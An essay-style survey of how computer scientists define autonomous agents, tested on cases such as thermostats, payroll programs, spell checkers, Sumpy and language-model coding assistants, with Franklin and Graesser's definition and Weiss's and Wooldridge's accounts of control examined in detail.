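# Definitions of autonomy in AI agents: programs, agendas and control

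## Agents, programs and the question of autonomy

In computer science, an autonomous agent is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them without a person directing each step. Researchers have applied the label to planetary rovers, software that filters email, air-traffic control systems and, more recently, coding assistants built on language models. They agree on little beyond that rough description. Some require only that a system run unattended, while others require it to control its own behaviour or have its own goals. Much of the dispute is about whether autonomy depends on where a system's goals come from, who decides what it does next, or both.

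### Programs, agents and environments

A program is a set of instructions that a computer executes. In the minimal sense, an agent is a system that senses an environment and acts on it. An agent need not be a program, since a robot or a school teacher also senses and acts. Every software agent is a program, but it is hard to say which programs are agents.

Whether a program counts as an agent depends largely on how strictly one reads "environment", "sensing" and "acting". An environment is whatever the system is in contact with. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, an early survey of the field, give as examples the physical world, a user at the other end of a graphical interface, a collection of other agents, and the internet. Sensing means getting information from the environment, and acting means changing it. A robot does this with cameras and motors, while software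 uses commands. They cite the "softbot", a software robot that works in a computer's file system. Its sensors include the command that lists a directory, and its effectors, the parts through which it acts, include the commands that move or compress files.

Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook defines an agent as anything one can view as perceiving an environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, object that this definition, read loosely, includes every program. If "environment" means whatever supplies input and takes output, "sensing" means receiving input and "acting" means producing output, then even a program that adds two numbers is an agent.

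Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998), in *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*, read the words more strictly. Their contrast case is MYCIN, an early expert system that gave medical advice. MYCIN had no sensors, so a user typed in the facts, and it returned advice that someone else might or might not follow. Because people handled both its input and its output, Jennings and colleagues say that MYCIN did not interact directly with any environment. This seems right if the environment is the patient. It is less clear if a user can be an environment, as Wooldridge and Jennings had allowed three years earlier, because MYCIN certainly interacted with its user. The thin definition can therefore classify a program only after someone has decided what its environment is, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

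### Acting, and acting for someone

Franklin and Graesser describe two everyday meanings of "agent": one who acts, and one who acts in place of another with permission. Researchers brought both into computing. A burglar is an agent only in the first sense, while an estate agent is also one in the second because he acts for a client. The person or system an agent acts for is called the principal. Russell and Norvig's definition doesn't mention a principal, but an IBM white paper that Franklin and Graesser quote describes agents as working on behalf of a user or another program.

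Franklin and Graesser base their definition simply on acting, because anyone who acts for another must also act. The logic is valid, but a definition that mentions only acting leaves out permission. An estate agent who sells a house on terms the owner never approved has acted, but he has exceeded his permission.

The two senses also lead to different definitions of autonomy. In *Autonomy Reconsidered*, Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz quote the computer scientist Henry Hexmoor, who considers a device autonomous when it faithfully carries a person's preferences and acts on them. They also quote a definition of autonomy as an agent's use of its capabilities to pursue its own goals, without any other agent intervening in its decisions about how to do so. Hexmoor's definition describes a good representative, while the other describes something closer to a free agent, so a system could do well by one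 standard and badly by the other.

### Why researchers wanted a definition

By the mid-1990s, "agent" had become a fashionable word. Wooldridge and Jennings reported a newspaper's prediction that agent-based computing would be the next significant breakthrough in software, and a consultancy's forecast that the industry would be worth about US$3.5 billion by 2000. They thought a field could make progress without an agreed definition, but they worried that unless researchers discussed its meaning, "agent" would become a "noise" term that people could attach to anything.

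In *What is an agent?*, part of a survey of software agents, Nwana (1996) cites a contemporary who counted print monitors and fax redial as simple agents. Nwana also quotes Leonard Foner's complaint that most commercial "agents" were barely autonomous, unless a regularly scheduled batch job counts as autonomous. Nwana gives two reasons why "agent" was so hard to define. The word was already used outside computing, for travel agents and estate agents, and within computing it covered very different kinds of work. Nwana warns that a loose enough definition would let one recast "any old software" as agent-based.

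When Franklin and Graesser told colleagues that they worked on autonomous agents and briefly explained the idea, the colleagues would reply that agents sounded just like computer programs. They wrote their paper to give a better answer. No answer has won general acceptance, and people who build agents on language models still use the word "agent" in several ways.

### Autonomy, automation and capability

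The word "autonomous" comes from the Greek for self and governance, and in philosophy, law and biology it still means something close to making one's own laws. *Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents* argues that robotics and AI don't use the word for any single concept, and that existing terms already draw the same distinctions more precisely. Two of those terms are automation and capability, and it helps to separate them from autonomy before asking what remains.

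Automation means that a machine performs all or part of a task that a person used to perform. In *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration*, Simmler and Frischknecht (2020) distinguish automation, which concerns how tasks are divided between people and machines, from autonomy, which concerns how much freedom the machine has while doing its share. Two self-driving cars that need no human intervention are both fully automated, but they can differ in autonomy. One may always produce the same predefined output from a given body of information, while the other learns, changes its behaviour and exchanges information with other machines. Simmler and Frischknecht count the second car as more autonomous.

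Goodrich and colleagues explain the same contrast with a toaster. An ordinary toaster is merely automated, because it runs for a fixed time whatever the bread and will burn a slice that browns quickly. A toaster that senses how brown the bread is and stops accordingly has moved towards autonomy in the sense they describe. But the toaster and car examples draw the line in different places. The browning sensor might follow a rule as fixed as that of the car with predefined outputs, so the same kind of behaviour counts towards autonomy in the toaster but very little in the car. Jennings and colleagues note a similar split. They use autonomy to mean that a system can act without direct intervention and has control over its actions and internal state, while others also require it to learn from experience. All of these writers agree that the absence of a human operator does not settle how autonomous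 a machine is, but they disagree about what does.

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, divide autonomy into self-sufficiency, an entity's ability to take care of itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. The early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA let them do. Because a mistake would have had very serious consequences, a sizeable team of engineers managed the rovers closely and left some of their abilities unused. The opposite error is to give a machine freedom to act on its own in a situation it cannot handle. It is clearer to keep "autonomy" for self-directedness and call self-sufficiency "capability", meaning how well a system can do a task, since a single word for both makes it hard to say that the rovers were able to do things they were not allowed to do.

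### Three questions

With automation and capability out of the way, researchers who define autonomous agents still part company over three questions:

1. Does the system keep sensing and acting by itself, or does it run once and wait for someone to start it again?
2. Whose goals does it pursue?
3. Who decides what it does next?

A system can be autonomous in one respect but not in another. The Unix program biff, which watches for new email and tells the user when some arrives, keeps running by itself. In their lecture slides, Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) describe its goal of monitoring incoming mail and flagging it as a delegated one. They call programs like this trivial because the decision making is trivial. Jennings and colleagues grant that a close relative of biff is an autonomous system situated in an environment, but they refuse to call it an agent because it cannot act flexibly.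 A human employee also works towards someone else's goals, but chooses many of the steps.

Authors use different criteria for autonomy. Franklin and Graesser require a system to act over time in pursuit of its own agenda, meaning the goals or drives for which it acts. The computer scientist Gerhard Weiss emphasises a program's control over its own behaviour. Bradshaw and colleagues report that Michael Luck and colleagues define autonomy as generating one's own goals.

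Two of the questions are ambiguous. "Whose goals?" may mean whose interests the goals serve or where the goals came from, and a system could in principle generate a goal by itself that serves only its user. "Who decides?" is ambiguous for any software, because a programmer wrote the code that produces each decision. One can say that the programmer decided everything in advance or that the program decides as it runs. Which description fits better depends largely on how much the programmer left open.

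### The test cases

It is easier to see what a definition commits one to by running it on particular systems. Franklin and Graesser supply the older examples.

The thermostat is the simplest example. Goodrich and colleagues describe one for a room with an air conditioner and no heater. Let T be the room's temperature and θ the target temperature, which a person chooses. The thermostat can sense only whether T is below θ. It has two possible outputs, on and off, and no memory. Its whole algorithm is to turn the air conditioner on if T ≥ θ and off otherwise. It applies this rule as long as it has power, and by cooling the room it changes what its sensor will register later.

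A clerk or a timer starts a payroll program once a month. The program reads the hours and rates of pay, works out what each employee is owed, prints the payslips and stops until it is started again.

Spell checkers come in two versions. In one, the writer finishes a page and asks for a check, and the program goes through the text, marks the errors and stops. The other corrects mistakes as the writer types. Both could use the same dictionary and the same rule for choosing a replacement, so they differ only in how they run.

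The most recent case is a coding assistant that uses a language model to fix software bugs, and it too comes in two versions. In the version built as a workflow, code written in advance fixes the order of the steps. When a user submits a bug report, the code fetches the file named in the report, asks the model for a correction, applies it, runs the tests and sends the user the result. The model writes the correction but doesn't choose any of the steps before or after. In the version built as an agent loop, the model receives the same report along with tools for searching, reading and editing files and for running tests. It chooses one action, sees the result and chooses again. It might run the tests first, or open a file that the report never mentioned, and it continues until it judges the work finished or reaches a limit set by the developer. The model, the user and the request can be identical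 in the two versions, which differ in whether the developer or the model picks the next step.

### What to ask of a definition

A usable definition should first get the clear cases right. A person going about her day is an agent, and a program that adds two numbers and stops is not. A definition that denies this does not help tell agents from programs. Russell and Norvig might not object to such a definition, since they offer the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way of dividing the world into agents and non-agents. Franklin and Graesser suspect that each definition, including their own, grew out of the examples its author had in mind. That is a good reason to test every definition on the same cases, including awkward ones.

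A definition of autonomy should also allow for degrees. Goodrich and colleagues describe a clothes dryer that adjusts its heat by sensing moisture, but that a user can set to a fixed heat. The dryer has less control over the heat in the fixed setting, which a yes-or-no definition would miss. Degrees of autonomy need not fall on a single scale, so anyone who calls one system more autonomous than another has to say in what respect. Bradshaw and colleagues point out that a machine can be low on self-sufficiency and high on self-directedness in the same situation, and that it isn't always clear which of two actions belongs higher on a scale. They cite a task force of the US Defense Science Board that had urged the Department of Defense to drop its debate over levels of autonomy.

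Someone who examines a system should be able to check whether the definition applies. The IBM white paper required "some degree of independence or autonomy". Franklin and Graesser ask whether this would cover a payroll program that called itself on a certain day of the month, and the phrase provides no way to decide.

Goodrich and colleagues go to the other extreme and offer a formula. They start from a system's behaviour potential, BP: every course of events that its algorithm can produce, from any starting state, within a time limit. The success potential, SP, contains only those courses that reach a goal state in time. The ratio of their sizes is what they call fulfilment:

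fulfilment = |SP| / |BP|

If the thermostat's goal is to have the room at or below θ within twenty minutes, and the air conditioner is powerful enough, every starting temperature in the allowed range leads to success and fulfilment equals one. Goodrich and colleagues take this to mean that the thermostat needs no human help, though they note that its behaviour potential is small. Anyone with a good enough model of the room could verify the fulfilment score, but it measures capability. A payroll program that always paid the right sums would also score one, regardless of who had chosen its goal or fixed its steps.

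## Franklin and Graesser's test for telling an agent from a program

A payroll program is a good test for a definition of agency because hardly anyone thinks it needs to be an agent. Wooldridge gives payroll as an example of work for which an obedient and unimaginative program is good enough. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser looked for a definition that would exclude such programs. They began with ten existing definitions and, for several of them, asked whether a payroll program would count as an agent.

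### Ten earlier definitions

Under a loose reading of Russell and Norvig's broad definition, the payroll program is an agent, because it senses by reading the hours and rates of pay and acts by printing the payslips. Franklin and Graesser conclude that anyone who wants to contrast agents with programs must define at least one of environment, sensing and acting more narrowly.

The broad definition is still in use. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) starts from it but reserves "AI agent" for software systems that include at least one AI model. This excludes an ordinary payroll program because it contains no AI model, regardless of what the program does.

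Most of the other definitions in the survey add a condition on behaviour. Pattie Maes of MIT's Media Lab required the system to act autonomously in a complex, dynamic environment to achieve the goals it was designed for. Franklin and Graesser were not sure that this excludes the payroll program, which deals with staff and hours that change all the time. Barbara Hayes-Roth of Stanford required continuous perception, action and reasoning. A group at Apple described an agent as persistent software with a specific purpose. Franklin and Graesser thought persistence was an important addition but doubted that an agent must have a special purpose.

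Wooldridge and Jennings required an agent to operate without direct intervention and with some control over its actions, communicate with other agents, respond promptly to changes, and take the initiative. Franklin and Graesser ask whether a payroll program with a graphical interface and a very primitive communication language would count as an agent.

Some definitions are too strict for their purposes. José Brustoloni required purposeful action in the real world, which excludes all software. The makers of SodaBot, a system for building software agents, required agents to hold dialogues and negotiate. That seems to exclude nearly all ordinary programs, but it also has little visible overlap with the definitions before it in the survey. Leonard Foner wanted an agent to collaborate with its user, be trustworthy and cope gracefully with misunderstandings. On the software agents mailing list's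 page of frequently asked questions, the compilers declined to give an authoritative definition and listed common attributes instead.

### The definition, clause by clause

Franklin and Graesser then collected clear examples and asked what they had in common. Their examples were people, most animals, some mobile robots, software agents in operating systems and networks, and artificial-life creatures, which inhabit simulated worlds inside a computer. (They say "most" animals because some, such as the sea squirt, act for only part of their lives.) From these Franklin and Graesser arrived at a definition with six parts. An autonomous agent is a system that:

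1. is "situated within and a part of an environment";
2. senses that environment;
3. acts on it;
4. does both "over time";
5. does so "in pursuit of its own agenda"; and
6. acts so as to affect what it will sense in the future.

An agent's environment can be very small. In a later paper, *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI*, Franklin (1997) explains the definition in more detail. He describes a thermostat's environment with a single variable, temperature. A person's environment is much richer but still limited, and for most of us it leaves out subatomic particles and the stars of distant galaxies. The agent is itself part of the environment, so a complete description of a room with a thermostat includes the thermostat.

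The agenda may consist of drives that evolved or goals that a designer built in, so software can satisfy this clause even if it was given its goals. The body of the definition never uses the word "autonomous" because, for Franklin and Graesser, a system that pursues its own agenda is already acting autonomously. They test this on an imaginary agent whose only drive is to do what George tells it. They count the agent as autonomous because consulting George and obeying him both serve its drive, though they consider it useless and close to the boundary.

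In 1996 Franklin and Graesser accepted that a payroll program acts on the world through its output. A year later Franklin took a stricter view. An action changes the state of an environment, but the thing that produces the change may be only an instrument, like a carpenter's hammer or a driver's car. Franklin says that the user acts when a program produces payroll checks, but that a thermostat does act, to keep the temperature within a range.

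This sorts the examples plausibly, but it doesn't help anyone apply the definition to a new case. Franklin also holds that only autonomous agents produce actions in the relevant sense. Acting is supposed to be one test of whether the payroll program is an autonomous agent, but one would have to know whether it is an autonomous agent before one could tell whether it acts. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, quote a more general complaint that many definitions of agency depend on other terms, such as sensing, action and goal, that nobody has defined.

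The definition excludes programs mainly through its remaining two clauses. The continuity condition, "over time", requires an agent to keep sensing and acting for some period, although Franklin and Graesser set no minimum. A software agent typically runs until it decides to stop, and an artificial-life creature often runs until it is eaten. More recent authors sometimes require more. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) also lists persistence among the marks of agentic systems, but counts building up state, context and experience as part of it. A thermostat with no memory can run for years without building up any of these.

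The last clause is the feedback condition: what the system does now must make a difference to what it senses later.

### Stating the feedback condition more exactly

Charles Petrie, an engineer at Stanford, heard Franklin and Graesser present the paper and asked for a version of their definition that someone could use to check a particular system. In response, they listed five things to describe: the system's environment, what it can sense, what actions it can take, its drives, and the mechanism that selects its next action.

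They describe the environment mathematically. Let X be the set of all states that the environment could be in, and let E(t) be its state at time t. A rule U : X → X updates the state from one moment to the next. U combines the changes that the agent makes with the changes that everything else makes. The agent's sensors return only some features of the current state, so what it senses at time t is

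S(t) = π(E(t))

where π is a projection, a function that keeps the features the agent can detect and discards the rest. (Franklin and Graesser use other letters for U and π.)

Franklin and Graesser do not use this notation, but their feedback condition is easy to write in it. A system meets the condition if a different action at time t could have changed S at some later time. The thermostat meets it because switching on the air conditioner cools the room, and the thermostat measures the room's temperature. The payroll program does not meet it. The program changes E by producing payslips, but π keeps only the hours and rates of pay, which the payslips do not affect.

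Franklin later explained the condition in terms of "structural coupling", an idea from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. As Franklin uses it, the system must be able to sense the parts of the environment relevant to its needs and act to meet those needs. This is stricter than the condition as just stated. A program that changed an irrelevant number and later read it would have feedback, but its sensing and acting would not be coupled to any need.

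### The payroll program, the spell checkers and the thermostat

Franklin and Graesser say the payroll program is not an agent because its output "would not normally" affect what it senses later, and because it runs once and then does nothing until something calls it again. They think one or both of these reasons rule out most ordinary programs, however broadly one defines an environment.

The word "normally" matters here. Suppose the program underpays someone, who complains, and the clerk enters a correction. Next month's input is then different because of this month's output. Excluding effects that pass through other people would exclude too much, as Virtual Mattie shows. Franklin's group built this program to announce seminars. According to Franklin, it emails seminar organisers and senses only incoming email. Nearly all of its feedback must therefore pass through people, and Franklin treats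 it as an autonomous agent. It is better to distinguish the two programs by how often they get feedback, since Virtual Mattie's messages regularly bring answers, while payslips only occasionally bring corrections. But that makes feedback a matter of degree, and the definition sets no threshold.

Petrie (1996) made a related criticism in *Agent-based engineering, the Web, and intelligence*. He liked Franklin and Graesser's paper but thought the phrase about sensing in the future was too open to interpretation for the definition to be objective, let alone formal.

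Franklin and Graesser say that a spell checker that goes through a page on request fails for the same reasons as the payroll program. The case against the spell checker is a little weaker because there can be some feedback between requests. If the writer accepts its corrections and asks for another check, it reads text that its own earlier output changed. It more clearly fails on continuity, since it stops after each page and cannot start again unless the writer asks.

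The checker that corrects words as the writer types stays active for the whole session, and each correction becomes part of the text it reads. Franklin and Graesser say only that it "might well be" an autonomous agent. They conclude that a program's task does not make it an agent, because both versions check spelling. Some tasks may still be specified so that only an agent could do them. For instance, correcting each mistake within a second of its appearance requires something that continuously monitors the text.

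A thermostat passes the test. It has only one or two senses, a single kind of action and an extremely simple control structure, but it keeps sensing the room and acting on it, which changes what it later measures. Franklin and Graesser admit that this is strange and attribute it to definitions giving odd results at the extremes. They place the thermostat and the bacterium at the low end of a range with human beings at the other end.

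Researchers still disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent. Teaching slides based on Russell and Norvig's book include thermostats in a list of agents alongside humans and robots, and *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) uses a thermostat to illustrate the cycle of perceiving, thinking and acting. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026), however, appeals to the intuition that a thermostat merely reacts and cannot evaluate alternatives. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) acknowledges that a thermostat senses the effect of its own switching but still places it below the minimum for an agent, because it only compares a temperature with a set value and cannot assess what is significant. The disagreement is about whether feedback and continuity are enough for agency, or whether an agent must also be able to make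 evaluations.

### Agents relative to an environment

According to Franklin and Graesser, a system is an agent only with respect to some environment. Their example is a robot with only visual sensors. It may be an agent in a lit room, but it is not one in complete darkness, though nothing inside it has changed. This follows from the definition, because sensing, acting and feedback are all relations between a system and its surroundings. Likewise, if someone disconnects the air conditioner, the thermostat will keep measuring the temperature and sending its signal, but the signal will no longer affect the temperature.

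Agenthood is still a matter of fact under this test, because once someone has specified the room, the robot either can see in it or can't. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) defends the more radical claim that whether a thermostat has agency depends on a choice of reference frame, which includes where one draws the boundary around the device and what one takes its goal to be. Two people looking at the same thermostat in the same room could then reach different answers without either being wrong about the facts.

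Franklin and Graesser's treatment of Sumpy, a program that looks after the files on a Unix computer, shows how important the boundary is. Song (1997), in *Control Structures for Software Agents*, describes how Sumpy saves disk space by compressing files and backs them up, only when the processor is not busy. It uses what roboticists call a subsumption architecture, in which each layer handles its own task and a programmer can add a layer for a new task without changing the existing ones.

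Sumpy has four layers: one wanders from directory to directory, one compresses files, one backs them up, and one puts the program to sleep when the system is busy. Sumpy satisfies the definition because it runs continuously and each file it compresses changes what it will find on its next visit. Franklin and Graesser point out that each layer can also issue commands to inspect the file system and act in it, has its own simple agenda, runs continuously and affects what it senses next. Each layer is therefore an agent too, which makes Sumpy both a single agent and a system of several agents.

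The compressing layer can suppress the wandering layer, so it is unclear whether the wandering layer is autonomous. Franklin and Graesser answer that a person in jail or in a lift has lost some freedom of movement but is still autonomous, because environments limit what agents can do. If the wandering layer is an agent, the compressing layer is part of its environment. The comparison with jail works less well if suppression stops the wandering layer from selecting an action at all, since a prisoner can still decide to leave even if a locked door prevents it.

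Not every part of an agent is an agent. A subroutine of Sumpy need not be one, for the same reasons that the payroll program is not. In some layered systems only the lowest layer senses and only the highest acts, so no single layer is likely to qualify. A group of agents does not always make up a larger agent either. Franklin and Graesser consider a set of scheduling agents that gather to find a time for their users to meet. The group has a common goal and may behave intelligently, but it lacks persistence because it breaks up once it has found a time.

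### Putting the payroll program in a loop

The payroll program fails on continuity and feedback, so one can try to add both. A modified version could run permanently and check the company's database every minute for hours that employees have worked but not been paid for. When it found some, it would calculate the pay as before, issue a payslip and mark the hours as paid, which would change what it found at its next check.

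The two repairs are independent, so there are four versions to consider.

| Version of the payroll program | Does it run continuously? | Does its output change its later input? |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk starts it each month | No | Not normally |
| It starts itself on a set day each month | Only if its timer counts as part of it | Not normally |
| A clerk starts it, and it updates a yearly total that it reads the next time | No | Yes |
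| It runs in a permanent loop and marks hours as paid | Yes | Yes |

The looped payroll program seems to satisfy the whole definition. It is situated in a database that it keeps reading and changing, and its changes affect what it later reads. It also has an agenda, in the same thin sense that a thermostat does. Franklin describes the thermostat's single drive, to keep the temperature within a range, as hardwired into the mechanism, and the program's drive to keep the number of unpaid hours at zero is hardwired in the same way. Anyone who counts the thermostat as an agent will therefore find it hard to exclude the program.

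A few extra lines of code can greatly change what happens when a program runs, even if it may seem absurd that they could turn it into an agent. Suppose that both versions have a fault. If the program that the clerk starts gets someone's pay wrong, it does so once, and there is a month to notice. If the looped program fails to mark the hours as paid, it will pay the same person for the same hours every minute until somebody stops it. This is reason enough to know about feedback and continuity, whether or not one calls the program an agent.

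Running a payroll program in a loop adds little self-direction. The program still pays each employee according to a formula that someone else wrote, and it has no more choice about the amount or whom to pay than it had before. A programmer has moved the decision to start from the clerk to the code. Petrie describes a similar change in a commercial search service that updated its results automatically, and says the service was not very autonomous because it followed a schedule set by the user, much like an automatic timer in a house.

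Petrie also gives an example that is close to a real version of the looped program. A printer daemon runs in the background and prints the files that users send to it. On Franklin and Graesser's definition it arguably counts as an agent, since each file it prints shortens the queue it reads next. Petrie finds it counterintuitive to call an ordinary printer daemon an agent, even if it sends the user a message when a file will not print. He then imagines a daemon that remembers that a file failed to print because it was on a remote machine that was down. When that machine comes back the next day, the daemon sends the user a message asking whether they would still like a copy. Petrie finds it more natural to call this program an agent, because it starts an exchange instead of answering a request. He requires this ability in the kind of agent he wants in engineering.

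A definition could also exclude the looped payroll program by requiring more than a loop. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agents built on language models, defines an agent by a closed loop of perception, memory, decision, action and feedback. It excludes fixed automation scripts that do not revise their behaviour as observations change. But what counts as revising is unclear. The looped program pays when it finds unpaid hours and waits when it doesn't, so its behaviour depends on what it observes, even though it always follows the same rule.

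Miehling and colleagues draw a clearer line by requiring a system to represent how its actions lead to outcomes and to adapt its behaviour when that relationship changes. If someone replaced the air conditioner with a heater, the thermostat would switch it on in a hot room and keep it on as the room got hotter. The thermostat has no model of what its switch does, so it cannot correct the mistake, and they exclude it. The looped payroll program would fail in the same way if someone reversed the meaning of the "paid" mark.

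### Fuzzy categories and useful subclasses

Franklin and Graesser expected problems of this kind. They hold that only mathematical concepts have sharp boundaries, and only because those concepts have no content. Concepts that apply to the real world, in their view, yield fuzzy categories. They therefore offer a definition in a mathematical style while "knowing full well that it must fail around the edges".

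The appeal to fuzziness is a fair answer to some of the hard cases. There is no precise number of minutes a program must run before it has run "over time", and that is no reason to reject the definition. But it is a weaker answer to the looped payroll program, which meets the continuity and feedback conditions as clearly as anything does. If it still seems wrong to call that program an autonomous agent, the problem is that the definition leaves something out, not that its boundaries are fuzzy. The appeal is also hard to reconcile with Franklin and Graesser's claim, in the paper's abstract, that the definition "clearly distinguishes" a software agent from just any program.

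Franklin and Graesser's other, better answer is that they wanted to define the broadest class of autonomous agents, which they say is too large to be of much use. Adding properties produces the useful classes, just as mathematicians define a very general kind of space and then study the spaces that have some further feature. Some agents learn, some communicate, and some move from one machine to another. Agents that both learn and move are a subclass of those that move. Several of the rival definitions describe subclasses in this sense. For example, Franklin and Graesser reclassify Hayes-Roth's agents as reasoning agents and Wooldridge and Jennings's as communicative agents.

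Franklin and Graesser also sketch a family tree of agents, modelled on biological classification. They divide autonomous agents into biological, robotic and computational agents, and computational agents into artificial-life agents and software agents. They divide software agents into those built for a task, such as Sumpy, those built for entertainment, and computer viruses. Because the tree includes viruses, an agent in this sense need not act on behalf of anyone who uses the computer.

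*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) takes a similar approach but sets stricter minimum requirements, which several common classes of AI system fail. It then grades the systems that pass on separate dimensions, including how they interact with their environment and how far they learn and adapt. Under both approaches, people can disagree about the threshold and still agree about what a system can do. For example, adding "learning" to Franklin and Graesser's definition would create a narrower class that excludes the thermostat and the looped payroll program, but both would still be agents in the broad sense.

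The properties that Franklin and Graesser attribute to every agent cause more difficulty. They say that anything satisfying their definition is goal-oriented, meaning that it does not simply act in response to the environment. It is hard to see how this is true of a thermostat, whose every output depends only on the current temperature. They also say that every agent is autonomous, meaning that it controls its own actions. The thermostat must then have this control too, although it follows one fixed rule and cannot do anything else.

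## Weiss's account: a program that controls its own behaviour

Gerhard Weiss, a computer scientist at the Technical University of Munich, made a system's control over its own actions part of what "autonomous" means, a requirement missing from Franklin and Graesser's definition. Weiss (1999) argues in the prologue to *Multiagent Systems*, a textbook he edited on systems of interacting agents, that computers will have to act more like individuals than parts as their tasks become larger and more widely distributed.

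Weiss defines an agent as an autonomous computational entity, such as a program or a robot, that one can view as perceiving its environment and acting on it. By "computational entity" he means that agents physically exist as programs running on computing devices, so he doesn't treat agents and programs as rival categories. Read loosely, the requirements of perceiving and acting exclude very little, so the definition has to rely mainly on "autonomous" to separate agents from other programs.

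### Two explanations of "autonomous"

Weiss explains "autonomous" twice. On the first page of the prologue, it means that an agent's behaviour depends at least partly on its own experience. On the second page, it means that agents have some control over their behaviour and can act without intervention by people or other systems. These are different properties, as a thermostat and a program that learns show, but Weiss doesn't say how they are related, and a reader could easily take them for one.

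The thermostat fits the second explanation well, because once someone has chosen the target temperature, it switches the air conditioner on and off for years without help. It is less clear whether its behaviour depends on its experience. If the current temperature reading counts as experience, then its behaviour does depend on experience, but so does that of a payroll program that reads this month's hours. If experience has to accumulate and affect later behaviour, the thermostat does not qualify, because it has no memory.

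Now suppose that the spell checker that runs on request can learn. It remembers which corrections the writer has rejected and stops proposing them. Its behaviour then depends on its experience, and after a month two copies that started out identical will treat the same page differently because their writers made different choices. But the program does nothing until the writer asks for a check, and we can suppose that it changes no word until the writer agrees, so it still cannot act without intervention.

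Michael Wooldridge, who wrote the first chapter of the book, supplies notation that makes the difference more exact. Let P be the set of percepts, meaning whatever a system can perceive at one moment. Let P* be the set of all sequences of percepts, and A the set of the system's actions. In the general case, an agent is a function

action : P* → A

so its next action may depend on everything it has perceived so far. A purely reactive agent ignores the past and responds only to the present, and Wooldridge uses the thermostat as his example. We can then say that past experience matters to a system if two sequences that end in the same percept can lead to different actions. There is no such pair for the thermostat. For the learning spell checker there are many, since the same misspelt word may or may not produce a suggestion, depending on what the writer did last week.

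Even this test is weaker than a test for learning. Suppose a thermostat switches the air conditioner on at 24°C and off at 22°C. At 23°C, whether the air conditioner is on depends on which of those two temperatures the room reached last, so the thermostat has to remember one fact about the past. Its past affects what it does, but it seems wrong to say that it has learned anything. Weiss requires only that behaviour depend "at least partially" on experience, which leaves open whether one remembered fact is enough.

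### Beetles, wasps and the experience criterion

Weiss's first explanation closely resembles one in a standard AI textbook. In *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig (1995) call a system autonomous "to the extent that its behavior is determined by its own experience". In a footnote, they acknowledge that the word is also used for vehicles that run without a person at the controls, and they call their own sense stronger. They had already separated the two ideas that Weiss's prologue presents side by side. "Stronger" is a little misleading because a system can meet their criterion while under immediate human control, as the learning spell checker does.

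Russell and Norvig's first example is a clock. Suppose its manufacturer knew that the owner would fly from California to Australia on a certain date, and built in a mechanism to reset the hands at the right moment. The clock would behave successfully, but they say the intelligence seems to belong to the designer.

Their second example is the dung beetle. After digging its nest and laying its eggs, the beetle fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance. If someone removes the ball on the way, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. Evolution built into its behaviour the assumption that it still has the ball, and the beetle never notices when this is false.

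A later edition of the textbook adds the example of the sphex wasp. The female digs a burrow, stings a caterpillar and drags it to the entrance. She goes inside to check the burrow, then drags the caterpillar in and lays her eggs. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, she drags it back to the entrance and checks the burrow again. She will do this dozens of times without changing the plan.

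The wasp is a more useful example than the beetle because she responds to what she perceives. She finds the caterpillar in the wrong place and retrieves it, whereas the beetle doesn't notice its loss. Russell and Norvig still fault her because she cannot learn that her plan is failing. This suggests that responding to the current percept is not enough for autonomy in their sense, and that an ordinary thermostat would have little or none.

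However, nobody gives either insect orders or steps in to help it, so both are good examples of autonomy under Weiss's second explanation. Franklin and Graesser also count most animals as autonomous agents. People may therefore agree about everything the wasp does and still disagree about whether it is autonomous.

Russell and Norvig don't require complete autonomy from the start. A system with no experience and no built-in knowledge would have to act at random, so they think it reasonable for a designer to provide some initial knowledge. Evolution similarly gives animals reflexes that keep them alive until they can learn. By their criterion, autonomy is also a matter of degree. A vacuum cleaner becomes more autonomous as it learns where and when dirt tends to appear in a particular house and relies less on its designer's assumptions about houses.

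They defend the criterion partly as sound engineering, since a system that relies on built-in assumptions works only where those assumptions hold. This is a good reason to want machines that learn, but it concerns capability much more than who directs the system. Suppose a company trains a mail filter on thousands of messages that its managers have sorted by hand. The filter's behaviour then depends very heavily on its experience, but the managers chose that experience so that the filter would do what they wanted.

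### Control over actions and internal state

The idea of control has a separate history. Wooldridge and Jennings's 1995 definition already required an agent to have some control over its actions and internal state, and they cite Castelfranchi for this condition. Wooldridge used much the same words in his chapter of Weiss's book and in his entry on autonomy in its glossary. The glossary entry adds that although people generally intend agents to act on their behalf, agents act without direct intervention.

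On page 29, Wooldridge defines an agent as a computer system that is situated in some environment and "capable of autonomous action in this environment in order to meet its design objectives". This definition is easy to credit to Weiss because he edited the book. In the prologue, Weiss also says that agents pursue goals or carry out tasks to meet their design objectives, but only his explanation of autonomy includes the experience criterion.

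Wooldridge had a reason to leave learning out of his definition. He observes that learning from experience is essential in some applications but unimportant or even undesirable in others. The controller of a nuclear reactor, an example he uses for another purpose, shows why it might be undesirable. Its designers would want to know that the reactor does not blow up in any possible history of the controller and the reactor. This is presumably harder to establish for a controller that keeps revising how it responds, so a fixed controller could be the better design. Wooldridge could still call a fixed controller autonomous, while Russell and Norvig would say that it had little autonomy.

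### Agents and objects

Wooldridge explains what he means by control by contrasting agents with objects, the units that make up much modern software. An object holds data, called its state, and methods, which are procedures that work on that data. In a payroll system, for example, an object might represent one employee. The programmer can make the rate of pay private, so that no other part of the system can change it directly, and make the method that issues a payslip public, so that any other part can use it.

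Such an object controls its state, since only its own methods can alter the rate of pay. It does not have comparable control over its behaviour, because the public method runs and produces a payslip whenever another object calls it. Wooldridge and Jennings mention actions as well as internal state because an object already controls its state.

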